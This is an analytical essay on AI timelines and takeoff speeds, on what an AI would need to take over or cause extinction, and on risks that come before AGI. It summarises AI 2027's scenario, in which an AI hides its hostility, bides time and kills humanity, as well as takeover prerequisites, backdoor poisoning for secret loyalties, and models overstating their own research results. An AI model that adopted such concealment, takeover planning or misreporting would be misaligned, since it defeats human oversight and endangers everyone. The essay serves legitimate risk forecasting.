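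In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 12. Cotra found the match surprisingly good, but others convert labour uplift into overall progress very differently. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guessed that a labour uplift of 5 would be enough to double overall progress. A METR note in July gave a guess of 3.5. Anthropic had said that doubling would take about ten times the uplift it observed, or around 40. Because these estimates are so far apart, we can't tell from a staff survey how fast AI progress is speeding up, even if every answer is accurate.

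Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks the reported uplifts are far too high. He calculated that if AI made each researcher 7 times faster, Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best models. He assumed that making everyone 7 times faster is equivalent to employing 49 times as many people, because people in large teams get in one another's way. OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade. The median researcher would give up 40% of headcount to keep using the latest models instead of GPT-5.2, which implies an uplift of only about 1.3 by the same reasoning.

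That comparison is a little unfair, because GPT-5.2 was already useful for programming and 1.3 measures only the benefit of newer models over it. The benefit over having no AI would be larger, though it is hard to believe it would be 12.

Tadepalli also argues that Anthropic has probably given its researchers more computing power for experiments, since faster researchers can make better use of it. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the growth rate of experimental compute would speed up overall progress 1.24 times with no change in AI's contribution. Tadepalli's later post puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, compared with METR's 80%. He inferred the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, and the company's own figures could prove him wrong. The split between compute and AI labour matters for forecasting because a company can't keep increasing the growth rate of its compute without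 more money and chips, whereas AI labour could keep growing through better software.

More direct evidence comes from what AI systems do in research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

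The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models to users. Weak spots like this limit the total speed-up. If AI did half of a researcher's work instantly and none of the rest, the researcher would work twice as fast. To work 20 times as fast, the researcher would need AI to do 95% of the work, so a large speed-up depends on automating even the last few kinds of task.

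AI has also become good at choosing which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended research tasks, with a fixed coding agent running the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task by 24 human experts. AI models' efficiency on this test had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Because experimental compute is one of the main limits on the feedback loop, this is some of the strongest evidence that the loop could accelerate.

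Inventing a new method has proved harder. Epoch AI, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), asked two models to develop a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their reports. Newer models did better, but they already knew about the method, so their results are weak evidence that they could have invented it. AI may be speeding up the search for small improvements while people still supply most of the important ideas.

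Even a Superhuman AI Researcher might not lead quickly to AGI. Tadepalli points out that METR studied only AI research, and that many people with long timelines expect the difficulty to come after AI research is automated. Companies can score a new training method in hours, but they may need months or years to find out whether an AI's business strategy or medical research was good, and they have much less data to train on for these tasks. The AI Futures Project's model treats AGI as a further milestone in AI research, which would be a mistake if the bottleneck is data for tasks like these.

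### How quickly would the world change?

Some people now expect AGI within a few years but aren't very worried about it. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, argues that they differ from worried people mainly over takeoff, because they expect AI to take a very long time to transform the physical world.

She suggests measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, robots and spacecraft. If in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists in these fields, the measure would be how many years of progress, at the pace of the last 20 years, the fields then make in each calendar year.

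On the fast view, the software loop produces vastly superhuman AI within months. Physical technology barely changes during those months, then makes centuries of progress in months or less. On the slow view, the loop becomes powerful only after AI has also automated physical work, including chip production, but the world would still become unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff at all. On their view, AI might speed up research modestly or only keep it from slowing down.

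The measure shows why people who agree about AGI can disagree about everything else. Suppose one country is six months ahead. If technology advances 1.5 years per calendar year, its lead is worth nine months of progress at the old pace, and its rivals can probably cope. At 100 years per calendar year, the same lead is worth 50 years. (It would be difficult to calculate an exact rate, since nobody has an agreed way to weigh a year of progress in batteries against a year in robotics.)

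Cotra adds that the people with the shortest timelines often use a weaker definition of AGI. Takeoff looks longer when measured from that milestone than from AI that could do all of a scientist's thinking.

Researchers have long held a wide range of views on takeoff. When the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within 2 years and a 75% chance that it would follow within 30 years. These answers are mainly of historical interest because they came long before anyone could observe AI doing research.

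Scott Alexander gives separate estimates on Astral Codex Ten for several events after AGI, by his knowledge-work definition:

| Event | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is obviously smarter than top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | no estimate |
| AI with its own labs and factories could advance technology by a century in a year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |

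He based the 10-year median for jobs partly on personal computers, which took about 20 years to come into use in most jobs after becoming invaluable for them. AI has spread faster so far, and a capable AI could help companies adopt it by doing the technical work and training their staff. He thinks adoption could take longer, mainly because of regulation. He gives no 75% figure because he expects other changes to have made the question obsolete by then.

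Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put much more weight on these delays. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it would end in superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

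This argument is strongest for work that depends on other people's permission or trust. A hospital can't replace its doctors the day a better model comes out, because it needs regulators, insurers and patients to accept the change. The argument is weaker inside an AI company, which can use a new model for its own research before anyone else has access to it. AI research could therefore speed up while most of the economy changes little.

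Under Alexander's median forecasts, AI would surpass the best human minds in most fields about four years after AGI, and people would still do more than half of all knowledge work for another six years.

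## What would AI need before it could take over or cause extinction?

A superintelligent AI could use only the information it had and the systems it could reach, so the date of superintelligence doesn't determine the date of a takeover. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, gives the example of Archimedes, who was probably about as clever as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity without algebraic notation, calculus and many later experiments. Luuk, a Pfizer researcher, adds that leaders of ordinary ability have done enormous harm after inheriting an autocratic state, because they controlled its budgets, officials and police.

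### What a takeover requires

How capable an AI must be to plan and carry out a takeover depends on how much people hand over to it. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), a superintelligence gains power mostly through office politics and lobbying. They think the story would still make sense if the AI were only as good at these things as a typical corporate lobbyist.

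An AI might also need knowledge that nobody has yet. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it only in 2012, after building a machine that could test the prediction. Similarly, an AI that designed a new weapon would have to find out whether the weapon worked. If existing knowledge were enough for its plan, the AI could skip this step.

An AI would need access to systems such as a power grid's controls, and probably to money and computing power. Knowing how to shut down the grid is useless without an account on its control system or a way to break in. Companies may grant much of this access voluntarily, because an AI that can act is more useful than one that can only advise.

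An AI would need human helpers or capable robots to do anything outside computers. It could pay or deceive the helpers, and they wouldn't have to know what they were working towards.

The plan would also have to work despite the human response. People could cut the power to data centres, isolate themselves from a pandemic or build defences in advance. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) objects that the AI 2027 scenario gives only one side the benefits of advanced AI. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin thinks that human defences would improve too and that an engineered pandemic might well fail to kill everyone. Kokotajlo replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that in the scenario's extinction ending, nobody learns how to make AI loyal to anyone in time, so people have no trustworthy AI to defend themselves with. Buterin's defence therefore depends on solving much of the alignment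 problem before the attack.

### The six links in Luuk's chain

Luuk turns requirements like these into a chain of six conditions for a catastrophe soon after superintelligence. "Fast" means minutes to a couple of weeks, and "slow" means months to years.

| Link | Condition | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | A superintelligent AI exists | The starting point |
| T2 | It already knows enough to cause a catastrophe, or it doesn't | No delay if it does |
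| T3 | It acquires any missing knowledge | Often fast in software, slow where it needs physical experiments |
| T4 | It turns its knowledge into control of something that can cause a catastrophe | Fast if security is weak, slow if several independent people or devices must approve |
| T5 | Knowledge and control together make it able to cause the catastrophe | Immediate, by assumption |
| T6 | It misuses that ability | Fast, slow or never, depending on its goals |

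A fast catastrophe follows if T1 and T5 hold, the necessary knowledge is already available or comes quickly, and T4 and T6 are fast. Luuk describes three routes. A dangerous system, such as an arsenal, may already exist behind a single barrier that the AI can get past. The whole attack may be digital, letting the AI test ideas at the speed of software. Or the AI may have to invent a new physical technology, in which case Luuk expects the fast route to fail at T3.

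Luuk tested the argument with a simulation in which an AI checks hypotheses one at a time. With probability β (its intelligence) it picks the most useful hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction *r* of the hypotheses are useful, then

chance that the next test is useful = β + (1 − β) × *r*.

A superintelligent agent with β = 0.9 can be at most 9 times as fast as an ordinary agent with β = 0.1, however hard the problem is. But this limit depends on the choice of 0.1. Luuk also ran an agent with β = 0.0009, which raises the limit to 1,000 times. Nobody has measured β for human scientists.

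In Luuk's simulation, a perfect agent needed 9.4 units of time to finish in the digital version and 902 in the physical one. Most of that difference comes from Luuk's assumption that each physical test takes 100 times as long. The simulation is therefore more useful for exploring the effects of slow experiments than for showing that experiments must be slow. Luuk calls the fixed test time the model's strongest assumption and accepts that better instruments could shorten later tests. Running many experiments in parallel would also help, but it wouldn't shorten a single experiment that takes a year.

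Adding approval steps to the digital version multiplied the superintelligent agent's completion time by 4.9 and the ordinary agent's by 1.6. Luuk concludes that such steps slow superintelligence disproportionately, which is true in relative terms. But the ordinary agent was delayed more in total (56 units, compared with 41), and the superintelligent agent still finished almost three times as fast.

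### Are the links independent?

Multiplying the probabilities of each link can mislead, because it assumes the links are independent. Under that assumption, five links at 50% each would give a fast catastrophe about a 3% chance.

Luuk's own definitions show why this could be badly wrong. Luuk counts hacking into a laboratory's network as a gain in control, but the hack also gives the AI access to all the laboratory's knowledge, which may then help it break into something else. Large-scale experiments also require permissions and equipment, so an AI with more control can learn faster.

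Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of quickly gaining the knowledge and a 30% chance of quickly gaining control. If these are independent, the chance of both is 9%. If an AI that quickly gains control has an 80% chance of also quickly gaining the knowledge, the chance of both is 24%.

Some causes affect several links at once. A more capable AI would be better at both learning and hacking, and a careless company would probably protect neither its secrets nor its equipment. T6 also affects T4, because an AI that intended to misuse its power would have a reason to seem trustworthy, and people give more access to systems they trust. The dependence can also help people, because a clumsy attempt to gain control might alert them and make every later step harder.

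The steps can overlap, so the total time may be shorter than the sum of the time each one takes. If an AI needs a year to gather knowledge and a year to gain control, it could finish in one year by doing both at once.

### What would AI need to live without people?

Self-sufficient AI could keep running and making more copies of itself if every human suddenly died. Cotra set out in Planned Obsolescence what this would involve if AI still ran on hardware like today's:

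- **Power and repair.** Robots would have to maintain the power stations, the grid, the data centres and one another, and replace whatever wore out.
- **Mining and manufacturing.** They would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, and etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines.
- **Construction.** New chips would need new buildings and new sources of power.
- **Adaptation.** Over longer periods, the AI systems would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

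At first, AI could run more copies of itself on the chips it already had by making its software more efficient, but those gains would eventually run out.

The milestone depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. An AI might be able to run a power station through robots while the station's owners still employed human engineers. If everyone died at that point, the AI might not be able to build the robots in time. Cotra expects the delay between AI being able to do such work and people building what it needs to last at most a couple of years, because AI companies and chipmakers would have strong reasons to automate. She also expects a confusing period in which a few people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain and nobody knows whether AI could manage without them.

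Until AI reached this milestone, killing everyone would also destroy the AI. An AI that wanted to survive, or had a goal that would take centuries of work, would therefore have to wait. One that didn't care about surviving, or wrongly believed it was ready, might act sooner.

Even an AI indifferent to its own survival might struggle to cause extinction this early. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer describes how a small team at RAND looked for ways that AI could kill every human. Firing all of the world's nuclear warheads, of which there are more than 12,000, would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone, but some communities would isolate themselves and the AI would still have to reach them.

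The team concluded that the AI would have to keep working after society had begun to collapse. It would also need to have extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, hide what it was doing, and persuade people to help it. The team still found extinction possible, through disease or the mass production of powerful greenhouse gases.

### Ten years or fifty?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, debated when AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10–20% chance it never happens.

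Lee mainly argues that physical technology always takes longer than people expect. Around 2020, he saw Starship's delivery robots working well on a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. Six years later, the company is much larger but its robots are still uncommon. He thinks we don't yet have a working humanoid prototype, and that going from one to 100 million or more cheap, reliable robots would then take another 10 to 20 years.

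Robots can dance but have trouble picking up a fragile object without crushing it. The human hand has a huge number of touch sensors and can move very precisely, and Lee doubts that today's hardware comes close to matching it. Cotra thinks software limits robots more than hardware does. If she is right, better software could make existing robots far more useful. Lee grants that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines to suit them, perhaps with bigger knobs.

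Self-sufficient AI would need enough working robots to repair the broken ones. A human body can work for decades and heals its own small injuries, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every week isn't worth buying, however clever it is. Self-sufficient AI wouldn't need to make a profit, but it would still have to keep up with the repairs.

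**Tacit knowledge.** Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing, leaving behind the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on many of these jobs, since chip production is so profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Her reply is strongest for chip factories. It is weaker for the thousands of obscure suppliers they depend on, where there may be little profit in automating each job, and where she relies on general-purpose robots instead.

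Cotra says manufacturers now make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If production starts at 10,000 a year and doubles annually, it reaches 100 million a year after about 13 years. To get there in ten years, production would have to multiply by about 2.5 every year, which is fast but not absurd for a new industry. Lee objects that the trend hasn't really started, because a robot that can't do the job shouldn't count.

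AI might also manage without robots. Cotra thinks a superintelligence could direct laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and that it would be hard to show this is very unlikely. Lee accepts that smart enough AI would probably find something, but thinks it could take decades to develop. Luuk's argument about experiments implies that the more this work depends on slow laboratory tests, the less extra intelligence can shorten it.

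They also disagree about how many people AI would need in the meantime. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people. She can imagine millions of robots doing most of the physical work, with only thousands of people filling in the gaps. Lee thinks the gaps are too scattered for that. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile. He expects that AI would still need tens of millions of people in a society where it makes the decisions and people wearing earpieces carry them out. But he thinks such a society would be possible at least a decade before robots could replace everyone.

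The number of people an AI would need matters a great deal for takeover. An AI that needed tens of millions would have to keep a whole economy cooperating, while one that needed a thousand could rely on volunteers or prisoners.

Cotra and Lee would both change their minds given the right evidence over the next few years. Cotra wants to see a graph of how good robot hands are getting and a survey of which jobs in the AI supply chain people still do. A rapid rise in sales of humanoid robots would impress Lee most. He expects companies to prefer specialised machines that automate 95–99% of a job, so people would still be essential for the rest.

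### How fast could industry grow after AGI?

Cotra's forecast is easier to believe if superintelligence arrives before most of the robots are built. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours in an interview that he expects this order because AI companies are trying to automate their own research first. Most of the outside world would therefore look much the same when superintelligence arrived, and the superintelligence would then need to start building the robots.

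Kokotajlo expects the industrial buildup to begin with human workers. A superintelligence could watch unskilled workers through their phones and tell them where each part goes. Companies could convert car factories to make robots, as American car factories switched to aircraft in the Second World War. Kokotajlo's group started with the speed of wartime production and guessed that superintelligence would be about five times faster. He argues that the best industrialists are already much faster than their competitors, which suggests that people are far from the limit of how fast industry can move. This is a reason to expect some speedup, but not a fivefold one in particular.

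In *AI 2027*, factories are making a million robots a month within about a year of superintelligence. Starting from 10,000 humanoids a year, reaching that rate would take about ten doublings of output, or one every five weeks. This comparison is rough because the scenario's robots come in many forms. *AI 2027* estimates that the new robot economy would double in about a year if it were fully independent, and faster while it could trade with people. The human economy doubles in about 20 years.

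Researchers at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, call such growth an industrial explosion. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide it into three phases. First AI directs human workers, then machines build more machines without human help, and finally factories build things atom by atom. They discuss whether the economy could eventually double every week and how much natural resources would limit growth.

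How quickly a robot economy could match the human economy depends heavily on its doubling time. Suppose the robot economy starts at 1% of the size of the human economy, and the human economy stays constant. The robot economy would catch up after about 6.6 doublings, which would take about 6.6 years if it doubled annually or 6.6 weeks if it doubled weekly.

The evidence that a robot economy could double very quickly comes mostly from biology. Grass can double in a few weeks and algae in hours, so physics allows something to reproduce that fast. A reader of Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* objected to treating these figures as an upper limit on speed, since evolution doesn't find the best possible design. But grass only has to make more grass, while a robot economy would have to make chips, motors and machine tools as well as more robots. Its doubling time would depend on whichever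 necessary part was slowest to expand.

### AI 2027 as a worked example

*AI 2027* is a scenario that gives a date for each step from automated research to human extinction. The dates below come from its "race" ending, in which the leading American company doesn't slow down.

| Date in the scenario | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | AI can do the job of the best human coder in AI research, faster and cheaply |
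| August 2027 | AI can do every kind of AI research task as well as the best humans |
| October 2027 | A committee votes 6–4 to keep using an AI that seems to be working against its makers |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence arrives, and people have their last plausible chance to keep control |
| End of 2028 | Factories under AI direction make a million robots a month |
| 2029 | The American and Chinese AIs arrange a sham peace deal that replaces them with a single AI, loyal to neither country |
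| Mid-2030 | The AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors |

The company in the story announces AGI in July 2027. People lose control of the AI about five months later, but nobody notices at the time, and people don't die until about three years after the announcement. In 2029 diseases are disappearing, the economy is booming, and people trust the AI more with each quiet week.

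In this scenario, the AI causes much of the delay itself. It could perhaps attempt a coup in December 2027, but people could probably still switch it off, so it chooses to work through the government and the army until success is almost certain. In a scenario like this, a long period without a disaster would be poor evidence that AI was safe.

By Luuk's definitions, this catastrophe is slow at T4 and T6, but it still kills everyone. Luuk's chain describes one way a catastrophe could happen quickly, so a slow link gives people more time to respond but doesn't make them safe.

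*AI 2027* is much less confident about its later dates. It describes its forecast through 2026 as "substantially more grounded" than what follows, and allows for progress in 2027 to be up to about five times slower or faster. At the slow end, the steps from March to December 2027 would take almost four years. It compares forecasting the later part of the story to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

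### Takeover without extinction

An AI that took over while it still depended on human workers would have a practical reason to keep many of them alive. People could lose control decades before anyone died as a result, particularly if Lee is right about robots. (They might also lose control gradually, with no takeover at all.)

A self-sufficient AI would no longer have that reason to keep humans alive, but we still couldn't predict when, or whether, it would kill them. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* points out that an AI with permanent control could kill everyone the next day, in a thousand years or never.

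In an estimate for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says an AI takeover would cause human extinction about 25% of the time and kill about half of all people in expectation. He gives a 15% chance that AI industry would wipe people out as a side effect, for example by boiling the oceans. Most of the other 10% comes from AI that actively wants to kill people and from deaths during the takeover itself. In the 75% of cases without extinction, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points to the 25 from extinction and brings expected deaths to about half.

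Greenblatt's figure for extinction isn't higher because an AI would lose so little by sparing people. He thinks sparing them would probably delay its expansion by less than a month and reduce the resources it could eventually use by less than a billionth. An AI that cared about people even slightly might therefore keep them alive, though perhaps only in shelters on a ruined planet. Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI would care this much at about 85%, and the chance that it would care and that this would be enough to save people at about 70%. A commenter who accepted the logic gave only a 10–15% chance that AI would care even a little. Much of the disagreement is about how likely AI is to care at all, which nobody has a good way to estimate.

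In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either few deaths or extinction. He argues that people would fight back, so industrial growth would be unlikely to kill them as a side effect unless they lost all their power almost instantly. *AI 2027* suggests they could instead lose their power over two years without realising it, and have nothing left to fight with when the factories reach them.

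Greenblatt also thinks a weaker AI would probably kill more people during a takeover, because it would have fewer ways to be sure of winning. If so, a takeover soon after AGI could be deadlier than one by a superintelligence with a large robot economy. The weaker AI would also be more likely to need some of the survivors.

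## Could a catastrophe come before AGI, or build up slowly after it?

AI far too weak to take over the world could still help people do enormous damage, so a catastrophe could happen before AGI. People could also permanently lose control without any takeover, if governments and companies gradually stopped needing them. That process might continue for decades after AGI is developed.

### Planning for the earliest plausible date

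In *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI* (2019), Alexey Turchin, who studies global catastrophes, argues that the median date of AGI is the wrong date for safety planning. Safety work finished on that date would have a 50% chance of being too late. He compares AGI to the collapse of a bridge, where engineers want to know the earliest date on which the bridge might fail rather than the median.

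Turchin also thinks planners should watch for dangerous AI rather than AGI. He defines dangerous AI as any AI powerful enough to create a risk of global catastrophe, whether or not it is AGI. It could act alone or improve itself, but it could also be a narrow system that helps people with dangerous research. In *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, Turchin (2021) imagines a benign AI that only answers questions, including how to build a nuclear weapon from easily obtained parts. Any reckless person with access to it would be dangerous.

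Turchin suggests preparing for the date by which the chance of dangerous AI reaches 5%. In a 2017 survey of AI researchers, the probability of human-level AI rose by about 1.25 percentage points a year. It therefore reached 5% after four years, which is how long Turchin's rule would have allowed for preparation. The median answer was 45 years.

The 5% is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and Turchin defends it only loosely, by comparison with a yearly chance of nuclear war of around 1%. He also treats the arrival of human-level AI as the danger itself, though he admits that it might take years to become dangerous. An early date is useful to planners only if they have something that would work by then, and Turchin accepts that some dates are too early to plan for. The survey implied a 0.003% chance of AGI the next day, but a rushed attempt to ban AI would probably fail and could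 damage slower projects that might do more good.

Turchin's rule makes the most difference when a forecast is spread over many years. Toby Ord's forecast for transformative AI, for example, reaches 10% probability nine years before it reaches 50%. But in the AI Futures Project's November forecast, AGI may well arrive before 2028, so the earliest plausible date and the median are almost the same.

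Reviewers of the 2019 article advised Turchin to remove his specific dates because they might encourage governments to pursue AI. He put them back in the 2021 version, which gives dangerous AI a 10% chance of arriving before 2030. In that version, he also acknowledged that some of the earliest predictions, for 2021 and 2022, had been wrong.

### Disease, cyberattack and war

In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger argue that different catastrophes become likely at different levels of AI capability. They think methods for controlling a superintelligence probably wouldn't help with narrow AI, because what narrow AI does depends mostly on the people using it. Today's models are much broader than the systems they had in mind, but making AI obedient still doesn't solve the problem of people misusing it.

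As Sienicki and Sienicki argue, evidence that AI could start a disaster doesn't show that the disaster would be existential.

AI might help a small group engineer a pandemic. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) found that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on practical laboratory questions in their own specialities. Doing laboratory work is harder than answering questions about it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 novices who attempted laboratory tasks similar to those needed to produce a virus. About 5% of the people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and the models it used are now well over a year old. Because it tested only novices, the trial is also weak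 evidence of how much AI would help trained biologists.

The RAND team concluded that even a terrible pandemic would probably leave survivors, so the harm would be permanent only if they couldn't rebuild or if someone kept pursuing them. AI short of AGI might help release the pathogen, but it would be much less able to pursue the survivors for years.

The figures for cyberattacks are better. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded this year by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of them, but when the total doubles and the share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, from roughly 700 to 1,400.

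Finding a flaw helps defenders only if they fix it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports VulnCheck's count of the AI-discovered flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. Maintainers had marked 217 as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to them. These figures don't measure damage, and a single flaw in a power grid could matter more than thousands in obscure programs.

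People can usually repair computers, so it would be hard for a cyberattack to do permanent damage. Turchin and Denkenberger describe an exception, in which malicious software with some AI abilities infects billions of sophisticated robots and causes human extinction. The world doesn't have billions of such robots yet, but the danger would grow if they became common before superintelligence arrived. Until then, a cyberattack seems more likely to end civilisation by starting a nuclear war than to do so directly.

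AI could contribute to a war by giving commanders bad information or leaving them too little time to check it, and nobody knows how well the survivors of a nuclear war would recover. Turchin worries about a state that gradually connects its surveillance, economic planning and nuclear weapons to one AI system. Governments seem to recognise some of this danger. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

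A war over AGI could also begin before anyone has built it, because its timing would depend more on when leaders expect AGI than on when it arrives. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) uses "social singularity" to mean an abrupt change in society that people cause because they expect advanced AI. He compares such expectations to a bank run, in which a bank fails because enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. A government that believed its rival was a year from superintelligence might bomb the rival's data centres, even if superintelligence was 20 years away.

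### Seizing power with AI's help

A small group that wants to seize a country usually needs thousands of people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can refuse to carry out orders. If AI did their jobs and obeyed only the group, the group would no longer need their cooperation. The group might be a government already in office, or people at an AI company with access to models nobody else can use.

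Nobody is known to have carried out a coup this way, so the recent evidence is indirect. Someone who wanted AI to be secretly loyal to them would have to hide that loyalty from testers. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026) reports that mixing clean, contrasting data into poisoned data that had little effect alone could create a hidden backdoor in small models. A backdoor makes a model behave differently when it meets a particular trigger. This finding makes secret loyalties more plausible, although hiding a simple trigger in a small model is far easier than hiding a plan to seize a government.

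Governments and companies are already arguing over who decides what AI will do. Anthropic asked the US government for assurances that it would not use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). This is a dispute about contracts and security, and it doesn't show that either side wants to seize power. But if AI replaced soldiers, whoever won a dispute like this would decide which orders the army could refuse.

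A dictatorship sustained by AI seems the most likely to be permanent of the catastrophes that might come before AGI. Dictatorships have ended when the ruler died, the army changed sides or the public revolted, and AI might prevent all three. The AI would probably have to be close to AGI to do so, since a regime that still relied on human engineers and police would be vulnerable to them.

### Damaging public reasoning

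AI that can persuade people could make it harder for a society to notice and correct its mistakes. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), an experiment that Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla published in November, had a less alarming result. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single openly persuasive conversation.

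These results are consistent if AI is very persuasive when people engage with an argument but much less so when it slips the argument into other conversations. A company might therefore have trouble changing its users' politics in secret, but someone who could get millions of people to debate an AI might be able to change their politics openly.

Neither experiment shows that AI can damage the reasoning of a whole society, where people also hear from rival persuaders, journalists and friends. Opinions can also change back. Bad public reasoning would probably do permanent harm only by leading to something else, such as a government ignoring warnings until it was too late to prevent a catastrophe.

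### A state that no longer needs its people

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states, markets and culture serve people partly because they need people. Voters and customers have some direct control, but there is also a less obvious pressure to serve people, because a country can't prosper for long if its workers are starving. As AI replaces human labour and thought, that pressure weakens, even if each improvement in AI is small.

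The same authors also presented the argument at a leading machine learning conference, in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). For the state, it runs roughly like this:

1. AI replaces workers, so the government collects less tax from wages and more from AI companies. It now has more to lose if one of those companies moves abroad than if a million unemployed people get poorer.
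2. The government replaces soldiers, police and officials with AI, which is cheaper and doesn't get tired. It also doesn't refuse orders, as human soldiers sometimes have when told to fire on a crowd.
3. Politicians ask AI which laws to pass, and AI writes the laws and applies them. People still sign the documents but understand less of what is in them. Human decisions come to look like a delay or a security risk.
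4. Elections continue, but voters have fewer ways to punish a government that ignores the results. They can't go on strike, because they have no jobs.
5. People try to reverse the changes and find that they would need courts, police and information that they no longer control.

In this story, humans could lose power without any person or AI wanting them to. A finance minister who encourages AI companies and a general who buys cheaper drones may be doing their jobs well. Steps 1 to 4 could happen without an existential catastrophe, as long as people could still reverse them.

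Some governments already raise most of their money without taxing workers. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a state funded by AI to one funded by oil. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have little incentive to look after them. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the state has spent a great deal of oil money on jobs and services for citizens. They are better examples of how a state can keep people comfortable while giving them little say in government.

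Norway also has plenty of oil and is a strong democracy, but it was democratic before it found the oil. This suggests strong institutions can survive a change in where a government's money comes from. The comparison with AI is worryingly imperfect, though, because every oil state still needs human soldiers and doctors, and a state with advanced AI might not. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* recommends taxing AI use soon, while governments still have a reason to share the money.

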